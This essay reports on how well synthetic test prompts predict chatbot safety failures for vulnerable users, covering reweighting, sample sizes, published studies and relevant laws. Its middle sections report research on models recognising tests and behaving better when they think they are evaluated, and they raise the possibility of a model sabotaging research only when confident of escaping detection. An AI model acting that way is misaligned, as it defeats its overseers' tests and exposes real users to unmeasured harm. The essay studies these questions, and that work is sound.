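|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1% | 70% | 20% |
| Indirect | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Coded | 20% | 5% | 30% |

The test score is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.95%. With the real shares, the failure rate is 0.20 × 1% + 0.50 × 5% + 0.30 × 20% = 8.7%, almost three times as high, even though the chatbot behaves the same way.

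This correction depends on three assumptions, and an error in any of them can change the result considerably:

- *The tester knows the real shares.* These could come from anonymised patterns in companies' chat logs. If only 20% of real messages were coded and 60% were indirect, the estimate would fall to 7.2%.
- *The test includes every kind of message.* If it had no coded messages, the other two kinds would contribute 2.7 percentage points, and the coded ones could add anything from 0 to 30.
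- *Real and synthetic messages of the same kind are equally difficult.* If real codes were harder to understand and the chatbot failed on 40% of them, the failure rate would be 14.7%.

The third assumption is the hardest to check without real messages. It probably fails for codes, because invented codes tend to be easier to decipher than real ones.

Reweighting also magnifies chance errors in small groups. A test of 1,000 messages with these shares would include 50 coded ones. If the chatbot failed on 10 of them, its true failure rate on such messages could plausibly be from 10% to 34%, so coded messages would add between 3 and 10 percentage points to the corrected rate. A tester who plans to reweight the results can reduce this error by including more messages of the kinds that are common in real use but would otherwise be rare in the test.

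### How many different prompts a test needs

Even if a test had the right mixture of prompts, a small sample could miss failures by chance. If a chatbot passes all 30 prompts drawn at random from a larger set, its failure rate on that set could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/30)). A chatbot with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 30.

| Different prompts, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
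|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

Running each of the 30 prompts 100 times produces 3,000 replies, but the limit is still about 9.5%, because repetition can't reveal failures on prompts outside the sample. Repetition only helps find prompts in the sample on which the chatbot fails occasionally.

These limits apply only if the tester drew the prompts at random. Thirty prompts that an expert chose by hand are not a sample of any defined set, so the calculation has no clear meaning for them. 1,000 near-identical prompts from a language model would give much less information than 1,000 independent ones. A larger synthetic sample makes the estimate of R_Q more precise but doesn't bring R_Q closer to R_P.

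### When the model recognises a test

Language models can often tell test conversations from real ones when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some real, and asked them questions such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. These results don't show that models recognise tests unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

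Models may also detect a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and real ones. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts gave no sign that the model had detected a test. A tester who searches the transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" will therefore miss many of the cases where a model has detected one.

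Some evidence suggests that such suspicions could affect safety scores. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied 18.0% of the time. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the reply, which suggests that a model may behave better when it infers that it is being tested. But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real, and some models complied much more often when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical. Recognising a test could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on what the model infers from it.

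If a model behaves better in tests, its failures in real use will come closer to the worst case described above, in which a chatbot fails on exactly the messages that look real. A model that can't recognise tests would show this pattern only by an unlikely coincidence.

None of this research used messages from people in crisis, and most of the tests were easy to recognise as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations from several standard tests, mainly of coding, mathematics and deception. It labelled at least 98.9% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, so a test message about self-harm written in ordinary language might be much harder to recognise.

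More realistic tests can be harder for models to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, rebuilt coding tasks from their colleagues' use of an AI assistant. When they showed models a real session and a rebuilt one, the best model identified the test only 62% of the time. But the models could still recognise scenarios designed to test whether they would sabotage research, partly because such situations are unusual in real use. Conversations about suicide do occur in real use, so the subject alone need not reveal a test.

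### How well test scores have predicted real failures

Williams and colleagues also had something that most testers lack: the failure rates of the same models in real use. They compared these with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult messages from real users that had caused earlier models to fail. The results for self-harm were as follows:

| Change of model | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
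|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 5.1% to 7.2% | 5.6 to 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 7.2% to 4.7% | 5.5 to 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 |

The failure rates in the two columns differ greatly because most real conversations have nothing to do with self-harm, so only the changes are comparable. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures fell by 72% on the difficult prompts but by only 26% in real use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, they rose by 41% on the difficult prompts and barely changed in real use. Small changes in the real-use rates may be due to chance, since even a million replies would contain only about 50 failures.

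In 16 of 27 cases across nine kinds of harmful content, including hate and violence, the difficult prompts correctly predicted whether real failures would rise or fall. When the real rate changed by at least half, the predictions were right in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give. These prompts came from real users, so unrealistic wording can't explain the wrong predictions. A test made of real messages can still mislead if someone chose them for their difficulty.

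Williams and colleagues replaced the difficult prompts with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. They removed the old model's last reply from each conversation and had the new model write another, which no user saw. This method predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 larger changes. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

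The method was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 10.6 failures involving emotional reliance per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 32.1. For mental health, the forecast was 3.1 and the actual rate was 5.2. Averaged over all 20 kinds of failure, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. Much of the error in the worst forecasts came from differences between the test set-up and the live product, which OpenAI may be able to fix. But the results for emotional reliance show that even a random sample of real conversations can understate a risk to vulnerable users by a factor of three.

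Outsiders can use public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI's models write new replies to conversations from WildChat. The failure rates were typically within a factor of three of those in real use, even though the conversations were two to three years old.

Sheahan and Carroll also found encouraging evidence for synthetic tests. They ranked 11 models from several companies by how often a judge found fault with their replies to WildChat conversations, then compared this ranking with one based on scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. However, both methods measured general misbehaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the rankings may mainly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts. Their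 agreement therefore does not show that synthetic prompts would correctly rank models on how they respond to rare crises.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Synthetic prompts can support some claims about a chatbot much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Whether synthetic prompts are enough |
|---|---|---|
| A fault exists | A recorded failure, with the product version and settings | Yes |
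| Model A fails less often than model B | The same prompts and scoring for both, and a difference too large to be chance | Yes for the test set; for real users, only if the order holds for the real mixture |
| Failures fell after a change | The same scoring before and after, on prompts that developers did not use to make the change | Often for the direction, but not for the size |
| The system is safe for teenagers | Failure rates among real teenagers using the complete product, compared with a stated limit | No |

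**A fault exists.** As with adults who pose as teenagers, a single transcript is enough, but it doesn't show that the fault is common.

**Model A beats model B.** Which of two models scores better can depend on the mix of messages. Suppose model A has the failure rates in the earlier example (1%, 5% and 20%), while model B fails on 4% of explicit messages, 6% of indirect ones and 10% of coded ones. On the test, model A fails less often, at 2.95% against 4.8%. With the real shares of each kind, model B fails less often, at 6.8% against 8.7%. A model that did better on all three kinds would rank first whatever the mix. Testers should therefore report results for each kind of message as well as an average.

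**Failures fell after a change.** Developers may have trained the model on the test prompts or very similar ones, so they need new prompts to show that the improvement is general. Comparing failure rates in real use before and after the change can also mislead, because changes in what users ask about could hide an improvement or look like one. Williams and colleagues found that these rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next.

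**The system is safe for teenagers.** This claim covers every kind of message teenagers send, including kinds nobody has thought of testing. It also covers age checks, safeguards and effects that develop over months, such as dependence on the chatbot. A developer must first say what failure rate would count as safe. If the limit were failure in 1% of risky conversations, a tester would need about 300 randomly chosen risky conversations with no failures to be 95% confident that the chatbot meets it. If risk were as rare as in Ash's conversations, finding those 300 would mean searching through about 30,000 conversations. A chatbot could meet this limit and still harm teenagers in ways the definition of failure leaves out.

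### Two published claims

Hull and colleagues titled their study of Ash *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*. "Is safe" is the most demanding kind of claim, and the title does not limit it to a particular group of users. In the study's synthetic-prompt test, Ash's safeguards blocked every unsafe reply to ten messages. This result supports only the much narrower claim that the safeguards worked on those ten messages. Even if the ten were a random sample of dangerous messages, the system could still fail on up to 26% of such messages. The study's real users are better evidence, but they did not include minors or people with active suicidal thoughts.

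Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a more limited claim about four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They report "no instances of research sabotage" across their set of tasks, in which each model acted as an assistant at an AI company. The study did not involve vulnerable users, but a tester who found no unsafe replies to teenagers could use the same wording, which describes what happened in the test without giving a failure rate for real use.

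They also explain why the result might not hold elsewhere. They tested few scenarios, the models could often recognise them as tests, and a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of escaping detection. Their conclusion that the tests provide "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage is therefore reasonable. One weakness is that people checked only some of the transcripts that a judge had flagged as possible sabotage, although all the ones they checked were false alarms.

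### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. This comes close to requiring that Q resemble P, but it does not require the data to come from real users. Article 60 allows but does not require testing in real-world conditions. A general chatbot does not become high-risk under the Act merely because teenagers or people in crisis use it.

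California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires some information from real use. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. But a count of referrals can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out everyone whose risk the chatbot missed. A rise in referrals could mean that the chatbot was detecting risk better, that more users were in crisis, or that there were more false alarms.

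Neither law sets a maximum failure rate for chatbots that talk to vulnerable users, or specifies how closely test prompts must match what those users write. A company could comply with both without measuring how often its chatbot fails teenagers in crisis. Other laws and regulators may require more.
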